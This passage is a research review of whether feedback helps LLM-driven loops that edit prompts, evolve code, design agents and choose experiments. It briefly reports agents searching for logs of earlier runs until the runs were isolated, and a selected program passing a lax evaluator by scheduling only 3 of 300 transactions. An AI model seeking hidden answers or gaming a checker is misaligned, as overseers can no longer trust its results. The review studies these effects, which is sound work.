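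The feedback probably still helped. Editors that saw no failures lowered the clean page's score by 35.4 points and the other page's by 12.4 points, although He tried only three such revisions on the first page and four on the second. On these figures, an editor can do better with feedback than without it and still leave the agent worse off than before.

The editor's written diagnoses suggest that feedback can also fail when the editor misidentifies the cause of an error. In five of six cases where the rounding rule caused the failure, the editor noticed that the agent had rounded when it shouldn't have and restricted the rule, and the agent then answered correctly. Another planted rule required the agent to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In half of the twelve diagnoses of these failures, the editor wrongly claimed that the agent had broken the rule.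 None of the twelve revisions neutralised the rule, and two stated it more firmly. This classification of the diagnoses is exploratory, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of who did it. One passage names an AI assistant as the only coder, while the statement of contributions credits He with personally classifying all 18 cases.

### Holding the target fixed

A second study varied the feedback while keeping the target the same. For each target failure, the editor saw that failure, another failure of the same type, or a failure of a different type. The study used an analysis plan written before data collection, scored the results on held-out questions, and prevented the editor from changing the line about length and format.

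Seeing the target failure, instead of another failure of the same type, raised the repair rate by 20.0 points for Qwen3-4B (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. A third agent, which answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs, showed no effect (−0.8 points). Its failures within each type shared causes, such as a helper function that read only the first page of orders, so any of them was as informative as the target.

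The table gives the results for edits confined to one part of the instructions or code. He chose that part using knowledge of the target or the bug.

| Failure shown to the editor | Qwen3-4B: target repaired | Qwen3-4B: held-out change | Shop agent: target repaired | Shop agent: held-out change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target | 69% | +1.8 points | 56% | +11.2 points |
| Another of the same type | 41% | +1.6 points | 54% | +11.1 points |
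| One of a different type | 31% | +1.9 points | 17% | +6.6 points |

Qwen3-4B repaired the target more than twice as often with relevant feedback as with unrelated feedback, but relevant feedback gave it no extra gain on new questions. It learned mostly things specific to the question it had seen. For the shop agent, relevant feedback added more than 4 points on new questions, because fixing a shared helper function helps with every question that uses it.

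Restricting where the editor could make changes also helped considerably, because it gave the editor part of the diagnosis. In He's experiment, Qwen3-4B was shown a failure from a different category than the ones caused by the rounding rule. Its revisions still repaired 65% of the held-out rounding failures when it could edit only the arithmetic instructions, compared with 8% when it could rewrite everything.

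He then let the edits accumulate over eight steps, keeping each revision unless it lowered the score on a separate set of questions. One loop rewrote the whole page at each step, and another rewrote a single part. The third procedure was GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that revises instructions after analysing failures, and its budget matched that of the whole-page loop. Scores on held-out questions rose by 14.5, 13.3 and 14.4 points respectively when the procedures started from the page with a planted rule, but changed by less than a point on average for each procedure when they started from the clean page.

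The three procedures probably reached similar final scores because there was only one large fault to find. The only planted rule was the rounding rule, which cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 10%. Arithmetic made up a sixth of the questions, so removing the rule should raise overall accuracy by about 80/6, or 13 points, and all three procedures removed it. Even a loop that picks failures at random will almost certainly come across such a fault. If the rule causes a third of the failures, the chance that eight random draws all miss it is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. Better diagnosis might have found the fault in fewer steps, but the final scores don't measure that. The comparison also had too few runs to detect small differences, with eight of each loop and four of GEPA.

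### Prompt optimisation with wrong answers

Much larger models can also improve their instructions without learning from the answers. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that treat a language model's written criticism like a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust a neural network's weights during training. Training on systematically wrong answers pushes the weights in the wrong direction, so if the analogy held, wrong answers should ruin a prompt too.

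Melcer and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The editor saw each question, the model's response and an answer that was presented as correct but was always wrong. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets. Even after 100 updates on the same wrong answers, the model had not learned to reproduce them. The tests without selection had 30 trials per version and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), so they could have missed smaller losses.

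Leaving the answers out altogether did lower accuracy on Web of Lies when the system accepted every new prompt without testing it. A missing answer does more harm than a wrong one because a wrong answer still shows the editor what form an answer should take. The responses themselves also helped the editor. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without any examples helped on two of the datasets, but optimisation with feedback did better on Web of Lies and arithmetic. Melcer and colleagues favour the explanation that the optimised prompts mostly contain general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short enough to avoid the length limit. An editor can see that a response was cut off without knowing the right answer.

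One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a mistake. In these puzzles the correct answer is occasionally "unknown", because it is impossible to tell whether someone is lying. A second model, acting as critic, gave feedback that wrongly treated one such puzzle as having a definite answer. The editor generalized this to all Web of Lies puzzles and instructed the agent never to give up. Accuracy rose because the agent had been answering "unknown" far too often. Someone who saw only the diagnosis and the higher score would probably have considered the diagnosis successful, although the edit depended on false feedback.

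The content of feedback sometimes matters, however. *STEVE* (2026), which introduces another prompt optimiser, reports that one round of feedback on failed cases improved accuracy substantially, while feedback on correctly answered cases reduced it sharply. That test changed which responses the editor criticised, whereas Melcer and colleagues kept the real responses and falsified the answer key. Both results are consistent with an editor that relies on faults it can see in a response. If there are no faults, the editor may invent some and break a prompt that works.

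### How selection can make false feedback harmless

Wrong answers did no detectable harm in the runs that accepted every new prompt, so selection can't explain the result there. False feedback may matter even less in a loop that does select, provided the evaluator still uses the true answers.

In the earlier example, edits have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, so the best of ten gains 3.1 points. If false feedback makes the average edit half a point worse, the best of ten still gains 2.6 points. If it also makes the edits more varied, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of ten gains about 3.3 points, slightly more than before. Judged by final scores, false feedback would then seem as good as true feedback, although it made the typical edit worse.

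*FGSS-BO* (2026) tested an optimiser built on a language model that received guidance based on shuffled results, while its surrogate, the component that predicts which candidates will do well, received the true results. Shuffled guidance led to faster early progress and true guidance to a better final result, but the confidence intervals for both differences included zero. The test provides little evidence about whether the search as a whole needed feedback, because the surrogate still supplied it with accurate feedback.

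Melcer and colleagues also looked at how selection helps. On Web of Lies, writing five new prompts at each step and keeping the best one only if it beat the current prompt gave significantly higher accuracy than accepting every new prompt. Writing and testing only one new prompt per step did not give a significant improvement. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from having more attempts and less from rejecting bad edits. In an exploratory test on arithmetic, accuracy fell when the answers used for selection were also wrong, but this is weak evidence because each version had only five trials.

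### Shuffled results from laboratory experiments

Choosing the next experiment isolates the effect of feedback better than rewriting a prompt does, because general advice about format can't help. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, asked language models to find genes that affect a chosen cell trait when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes out of more than 18,000 and then saw the results, which the experimenters looked up in existing data. In the altered version, they paired each gene with another gene's result, so the numbers looked realistic but contained no information about which genes affected the trait.

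Averaged over the five datasets, the models found these numbers of relevant genes, or hits:

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 39 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 30 |

None of the models did better with true results. Picking 640 genes at random would find about 31 hits, so the small Qwen model showed no useful prior knowledge either. Claude beat chance because of what it already knew about genes.

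The results did contain usable information. Gupta and colleagues gave two standard statistical methods the same results, along with the language model's numerical representations of the genes. In nine of ten comparisons with Llama and Qwen, at least one of the two methods found more hits than the language model. On one dataset, one method found 148 hits, while Claude found 59.

Later work contradicts the general conclusion that language models can't learn from such results. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of data, microscope images of treated cells. Its 800 independent experiments compared an agent that updated its hypotheses after each result with a baseline that relied only on its training. According to *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), these experiments showed that sufficiently capable models can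 benefit substantially from feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* also tested language models on gene screens, and every model performed worse when the information about which genes were hits was hidden. A model trained specifically to adapt to results still did better than the general-purpose ones.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that newer models are better at using results, since the models Gupta and colleagues tested with shuffled results date from 2024. But the experiments also use different data, and shuffling results can do harm that hiding them can't.

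Feedback doesn't reliably help, even in studies from 2026. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposed hypotheses and a separate numerical program fitted and compared them. Hiding the program's output from the language model generally made predictions worse, even though the program worked as before. But *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) reports no detectable gain in ranking candidates when a language model controlled the search, compared with random edits. The language model did better in only 20 of 36 assays. Repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation, and replacing a detailed diagnostic report with a single score made almost no difference. A detailed report may add little when there are so few laboratory measurements to learn from.

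### When prior knowledge overrides the evidence

A capable model may ignore evidence because it already has an answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with recent agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions by analysing data on gene activity in single cells. For each question, Zhang and Li made versions of the data files with the evidence intact, removed, or reversed to support a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

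After harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of the cells, the agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases, exactly as often as when they ran twice on the original data. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They said in only 35% of these runs that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those they gave the original answer anyway. In one run, an agent noted that the gene it was looking for was missing from the data but chose it as "the only option left".

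When the evidence was reversed, the agents switched to the newly supported answer in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict with established biology, which can be a reasonable ground for distrusting data. The Claude agents scored 95% on the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were correct and responded to both the withdrawal and the reversal of the evidence.

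To test whether prior knowledge was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents had been able to do the analysis with the original names too.

Prior knowledge improves an automated research system's early proposals, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it can also keep the system from noticing the unexpected results it could learn most from. The benchmark made this problem worse because agents lost credit for following the reversed data. A loop that selected agents by this kind of score would tend to favour good recall over attention to the data.

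### Hidden rules in invented worlds

Another way to separate what an AI system infers from evidence from what it recalls is to test it in an invented world where recall misleads it. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) did this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. They built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about five rules that differ from those on Earth. A research agent called Albert had three to six simulated instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. In each cycle, one part of Albert proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiment.

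GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The rules contradict ordinary science, so the agents are unlikely to have recalled them. Their successes are therefore good evidence that current models can learn something new from experiments they design themselves.

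The scoring overstates the agents' performance, though, because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world. If an agent has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules, it finds two per run on average, but the best of three runs averages 2.9. They also didn't deduct points for false rules, so an agent could list many guesses without penalty. Asking Albert for a theory before it has run any experiments would show how many rules it can find by guessing. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so the experimenters had to isolate the runs from one another.

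To test whether lessons carry over between runs, Rowstron and Chadha gave Albert a separate task, finding the best mixture of 40 compounds from noisy measurements. Some versions of Albert could pass on general advice, such as repeating a promising measurement in case it was a fluke, but not the mixtures themselves. Over 50 runs per version, they saw surprisingly little automatic benefit from this memory or from letting Albert write its own code. Some agents used code to run small, careful checks, while others built elaborate optimisers that used up their experiments or ran out of time.

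## Agent design and code evolution compared with simple repeated sampling

Another way to measure what memory and feedback contribute is to leave them out. In repeated sampling, a language model gets the same prompt many times, the evaluator scores every answer, and the best one becomes the result. This method uses selection and the model's prior knowledge but not feedback, because no attempt depends on an earlier one. If an elaborate system does no better with the same budget, its archive and its rules for choosing parents add little.

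### Agent design with and without earlier designs

ADAS, which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024, relies heavily on an archive of past agents. The archive starts with seven hand-written agents, including one that prompts the model to reason step by step and another that takes a majority vote among several answers. In each round, a meta-agent reads the code and scores of every agent so far, writes a new one, and debugs it if it crashes. The method assumes that the meta-agent designs better agents as the archive grows.

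El and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing three versions of the meta-agent. One received all earlier designs, as in ADAS, one received only the seven starting agents, and one received the seven agents with the highest scores so far. GPT-4o designed 30 agents per run, and those agents ran on GPT-3.5. The table shows the average held-out scores for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best starting agent | All past designs shown | No past designs shown | Best designs shown |
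| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worst when it was shown all past designs, though most of that gap comes from MGSM. On the other three benchmarks, showing it no past designs beat showing it all of them by only 1.3 points on average. Showing all of them also made each new design more expensive than the last, because the prompt kept growing.

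El and colleagues conclude that the meta-agent learns better when it sees only the best designs. The held-out scores support showing only the best designs over showing all of them, but not over showing none. On the questions used for selection, the 15 best agents in a run averaged 53.1 when the meta-agent saw the best designs and 51.2 when it saw none. On held-out questions, the selected agent scored 0.7 points lower when the meta-agent saw the best designs than when it saw none. New agents may have inherited features that happened to suit the selection questions. However, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 8 points on a single benchmark, so a 0.7-point difference is not evidence for either approach.

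The designed agents also cost more to run than the starting agents. On DROP and MMLU, when the meta-agent had seen no past designs, a designed agent became cheaper per correct answer after about 15,000 questions. In all other cases, the designed agents never became cheaper per correct answer.

### How AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the loop to programs whose results a computer can check. In one of its problems, a program must fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. A language model then receives a good program and some others from the archive, and writes a modified version. AlphaEvolve keeps programs in the archive for variety as well as high scores, so that the search doesn't refine only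 one idea. It raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586.

Google DeepMind has kept AlphaEvolve's code private, so outsiders compare their methods with similar open systems. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs in fewer attempts. It keeps several separate populations of programs, shows the model more than one earlier program at a time, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and saves money by using cheaper models for some proposals.

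### Two simple methods on the same budget

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first is independent sampling:

1. Give the model a description of the problem and ask for a program that solves it.
2. Repeat the same request until the budget runs out.
3. Run every program and keep the best result.

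The second is sequential sampling:

1. Ask for 20 programs using only the description.
2. Run them and drop those that crash.
3. Ask for another 20. For each request, add three of the surviving programs, chosen at random, and their scores to the prompt.
4. Continue for ten generations, then start again from scratch.
5. Keep the best result from any generation.

Sequential sampling gives the model some feedback, because each prompt after the first generation contains earlier programs and their scores. But the method has no archive and does not select parents by score.

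Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of Pro and two cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. The comparison includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
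| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
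| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. Sequential sampling can therefore fairly be called "competitive" with ShinkaEvolve, but independent sampling was somewhat worse.

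A poor setup is unlikely to explain ShinkaEvolve's results. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted some settings in ShinkaEvolve's favour. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and luck may have decided several of the comparisons.

For the simple methods, they estimated how much luck mattered. If c of n sampled programs are at least as good as ShinkaEvolve's best, the chance that a smaller budget of k programs includes at least one of them is

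1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For example, if 5 of 2,000 programs are good enough, a budget of 400 finds one about 67% of the time. A sampler can therefore reach a high score even if hardly any of its proposals are good, provided that the evaluator recognises the ones that are.

The simple methods did even better at writing heuristics for ten hard optimisation problems, such as those in programming contests. With 50 programs per problem, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. However, complex systems may need more than 50 attempts before their archives become useful.

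### What the sampler already knows

The success of repeated sampling counts against elaborate search procedures and memory, but it does not show that the search was blind, because the samples come from a model with extensive knowledge of geometry, programming and numerical optimisation. The programs can also run their own searches. On the mathematical problems, each program had up to five minutes of computing time, enough to adjust the positions of the circles thousands of times before returning its best arrangement.

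ShinkaEvolve could tie with simple repeated sampling and still learn from its results. Prompts that contain earlier programs are longer and cost more, so the same budget buys fewer proposals. If feedback makes each proposal better, the two effects may cancel out.

People also supply a lot of the knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes suggestions to vary the circle sizes, place larger circles towards the middle, and use a particular kind of numerical optimiser. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that contained little more than the problem and the checking code. Six runs are weak evidence, since a split this favourable to the standard prompt would occur one time in five if the prompt made no difference.

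The same expert prompt made the simple methods slightly worse. The best sum fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers watched it fail and wrote the hints to prevent those errors. If so, some of the system's apparent efficiency comes from its developers' earlier trials.

### The human choice of search space

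The way people formulate a problem can matter more than the method that searches for a solution. The clearest example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, a description of f as a combination of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Under certain conditions, the product A(f) × A(f̂) can't fall below some constant, and mathematicians want to know how large that constant is. Any suitable function puts an upper limit on it. AlphaEvolve searched among functions of the form

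f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²)

where H₄ₙ are standard polynomials and the program chooses the weights α₀ to α₃. Earlier mathematicians had used the same form to reach a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved this to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed weights up to α₇ and rescaled the polynomials to keep the calculations accurate. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Search within the old formulation had lowered the limit by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much. Restricting the search space worsened the results. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods ended at the same sum of 2.514.

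A bad starting point can restrict the search in the same way. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) found that all their methods reached only about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score on the problem of sums and differences of sets. The starting program looked for sets of whole numbers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run, they removed the starting program and told the model what good sets look like, and the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. That run also used a different model and gave the programs more time, so the hint may not explain the whole improvement.

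In these examples, the informed decision that mattered most was a person's choice of where to search. Neither ShinkaEvolve nor the simple methods could change the problem formulation, so the experiments don't show whether a language model could have made the same improvement if it had been free to do so.

### Agent scaffolds selected by noise

Gideoni and colleagues also compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling as methods of designing scaffolds for questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano and could call it up to ten times per question. Each method designed a series of scaffolds and selected the one that scored best on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each question. The researchers then tested the selected scaffolds on the held-out 2025 competition.

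The scaffolds that the three methods selected all scored more than 10 points lower on the held-out test. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but hand-written scaffolds that took a majority vote among five or ten answers lost only about 5 points and beat every selected scaffold.

Noise can explain most of the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that measuring a scaffold's accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points takes more than 60 attempts at each question. With three attempts, the standard deviation is about √20 times as large, or 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good and equally noisy, the best measured score would exceed their true accuracy by about 5 points on average. Adding the 5 points due to harder questions gives a fall of about 10 points, roughly what they observed.

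Rescoring the selected scaffolds more carefully, with ten attempts per question, removed the apparent differences between methods. A ShinkaEvolve scaffold then beat one from independent sampling 49% of the time. This is evidence that neither method ended up with better scaffolds, but the methods may still differ in how well they design them, because noisy selection may have discarded the best ones. The comparison with ADAS is also less fair because its meta-agent was the older GPT-4o, while independent sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ADAS often produced scaffolds that crashed.

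To fix this, Gideoni and colleagues gave every scaffold an inexpensive test and repeated it for the top 20%. They then selected the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run, rather than the one with the highest average. With this procedure, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones but only roughly matched a majority vote among ten answers, which takes a few lines to write by hand. The method of proposing scaffolds had not changed, so the improvement came from better selection.

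### When error messages matter

Feedback mattered more in machine-learning contests. Gideoni and colleagues compared the simple methods with AIDE, a code evolution system built for such contests, on ten past contests from the website Kaggle. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 24 hours and one graphics card per contest.

First attempts almost never ran, because the data contained details that the contest descriptions left out, such as categories with too few examples for the program's method. Gideoni and colleagues therefore added a debugging step to both simple methods, which let the model see the error message and correct the program until it worked. With this step, even "independent" samples used feedback within each attempt, although they still shared no information with one another.

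Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in two of the ten contests, and sequential sampling did so in six. AIDE and sequential sampling would each have won medals in five contests, compared with three for independent sampling. Seeing earlier programs that worked probably helped, because they contain solutions to the problems that make a first attempt crash. Sequential sampling chose these programs at random, so they did not need to be the best.

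Error messages show exactly what went wrong, and the model can usually fix it. A low score on a mathematical problem provides much less information. This would explain why feedback was essential in the contests but of doubtful value in much of the mathematics.

### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Whether a comparison between evolution and repeated sampling is fair depends on how the budget is measured. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens because its prompt contained earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Allowing each method the same number of proposals therefore gives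 evolution about six times as many tokens as repeated sampling.

Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle task, where a program must place 11 points inside a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues think that a good program for this task can be improved many times, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as improving an existing program.

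They also found that selection had rewarded cheating. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one system appeared to beat the sampler by a factor of five. Its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator had accepted the incomplete schedule. When only complete schedules counted, the lead shrank to 2%.

Measuring the budget in tokens instead of proposals reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%, so a larger budget does not explain most of the lead that remained after cheating programs were removed. Small percentages can also matter in mathematics. Two of the three systems led by 4% on circle packing, while AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by only 0.07%.

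Comparing the methods at equal tokens shows which is the better use of money, while comparing them at equal numbers of proposals is more informative about whether earlier programs improve the next one. If evolution and sampling tie at equal tokens, one evolved proposal is worth about six independent samples, so the earlier programs in the prompt must be helping. They may help only by giving the model a good program to copy and modify, without the model understanding why that program scored well.

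The size of evolution's lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% at equal tokens on the three computer systems tasks, and by more than 50% on one of them. With Claude Haiku 4.5, results on the two mathematical tasks were similar to those with GPT-5 mini. Evolution with Haiku also clearly beat repeated prompting in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), where the programs divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Over 64 proposals, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. That comparison matched the number of proposals, so evolution may have used more tokens.

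Ranking systems on a single run of each is unreliable. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same IBM team compared one run of each system with the best of forty. On a task about sending data between cloud computers, EvoX came last with one run and first with forty. The comparisons between ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods could reverse in the same way, because they used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

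### Editing the best program so far

Hill Sampling, as Beck and colleagues call it, is a method with very little memory that falls between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system. The model writes many edits to one program, the best result replaces that program, and the process repeats. The prompt contains the current best program but not its score or any information about failed edits.

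On circle packing, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. Its best run slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's result after 14 rounds of 512 edits and took less than five hours on eight GPUs. The two methods did equally well on sums and differences of sets. On Erdős' minimum overlap, Hill Sampling produced the best single result, although repeated sampling also had a high average.

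Selection alone, without any diagnosis, could explain this advantage, because each round of Hill Sampling starts from the last winner, while repeated sampling always starts from the same place.

On Erdős' problem, Beck and colleagues also added several features of larger systems: an archive of top programs, deliberately dissimilar programs, separate populations, and the program's output as feedback. None gave a significant gain, and nearly all lowered the average. But they ran each version only about three times, so they could have missed modest benefits.

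A much larger experiment had a similar result. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems, using four open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters to generate more than 3.1 million programs. Their baseline, like Hill Sampling, always edited the best program so far. The most successful alternative edited a random earlier program 20% of the time. Its advantage looked significant by itself (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the number of procedures tried (p = 0.68). OpenEvolve's complete procedure, an open version of AlphaEvolve, ranked lowest.

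Some procedures did much better than the baseline on particular problems with particular models, but nobody could have predicted which ones. Gupta and colleagues instead started 12 runs with different procedures, dropped the weakest at three checkpoints based on their results so far, and completed only one. This raised the average score to 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five complete runs of the baseline using the same amount of computing. Feedback thus helped to decide which search to continue, even though more elaborate ways of choosing parents within a search had no reliable benefit.

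### Larger budgets

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had already found an arrangement of 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. On a small budget of $20, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods reached 438 at most. Their programs mostly tried to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive but did worse than the simple methods, so AlphaEvolve's lead seems to depend less on having an archive than on the budget or the knowledge its developers supplied.

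Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to remain competitive on larger budgets, but the runs that Oved and colleagues analysed give some reason to doubt this. By the end of their comparison, doubling the number of independent samples raised the best score by only 0% to 4%, while the evolutionary systems were still improving. Stopping the comparison there therefore favoured sampling, and evolution would probably increase its lead on a larger budget.

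The best evidence for simple methods at higher cost comes from formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic agent that runs several independent copies of a prover on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Gideoni and colleagues, this agent was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

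However, each copy of the basic agent does get feedback as it revises its own proof over many turns. Whenever the proof fails to compile, the proof checker Lean returns an error message that guides the next revision. The agent's success is evidence that separate attempts can do well without a shared archive, but not that they would do well without feedback on their own mistakes.

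## Language-model agents compared with classical optimisers in model training

Classical optimisers are numerical algorithms that choose a program's settings. Unlike repeated sampling, which uses a language model without feedback, they use feedback from earlier trials and no language model. The only prior information they have about neural networks is the range people specify for each setting, so any success beyond luck comes from the results of the current run. Comparing them with language-model agents on the same training task therefore shows what prior knowledge is worth relative to careful use of past scores.

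### Autoresearch and three classical methods

One such task comes from autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters. It starts each edit from the best script so far, sees the results of earlier experiments, and may change the network's design, the training method or any setting. The new script trains the model for five minutes on one graphics card. The evaluator then measures bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoresearch reached about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 experiments.

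The simplest classical method is random search, which draws every setting from its permitted range and ignores all earlier results.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value x is in the good group, l(x), and in the rest, g(x). It then tries values with a high ratio l(x)/g(x). For example, if learning rates near 0.04 make up 30% of the good trials and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3 and TPE tries more values near 0.04.

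CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over all the settings. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates that did best, adjusts how widely it samples, and stretches the distribution in directions that worked. If deeper networks do well only with lower learning rates, CMA-ES adapts the distribution so that candidates with deeper networks tend to have lower learning rates.

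Random search has matched more elaborate methods before. In the late 2010s, researchers used large amounts of computing power for neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) then reported that random search performed about as well as leading methods on two standard benchmarks. This was probably because people had restricted the search to designs that mostly worked, so much of the performance came from their choice of search space.

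### Tuning fourteen settings

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on the autoresearch task. They extracted 14 settings from the script automatically and chose a range for each by hand. The settings include the number of layers, the batch size, several learning rates, and how much of the preceding text each layer can use. Every method started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991, and had three runs with 24 hours of training time each. The 24 hours did not include the time language models took to write their proposals, which favours the language models.

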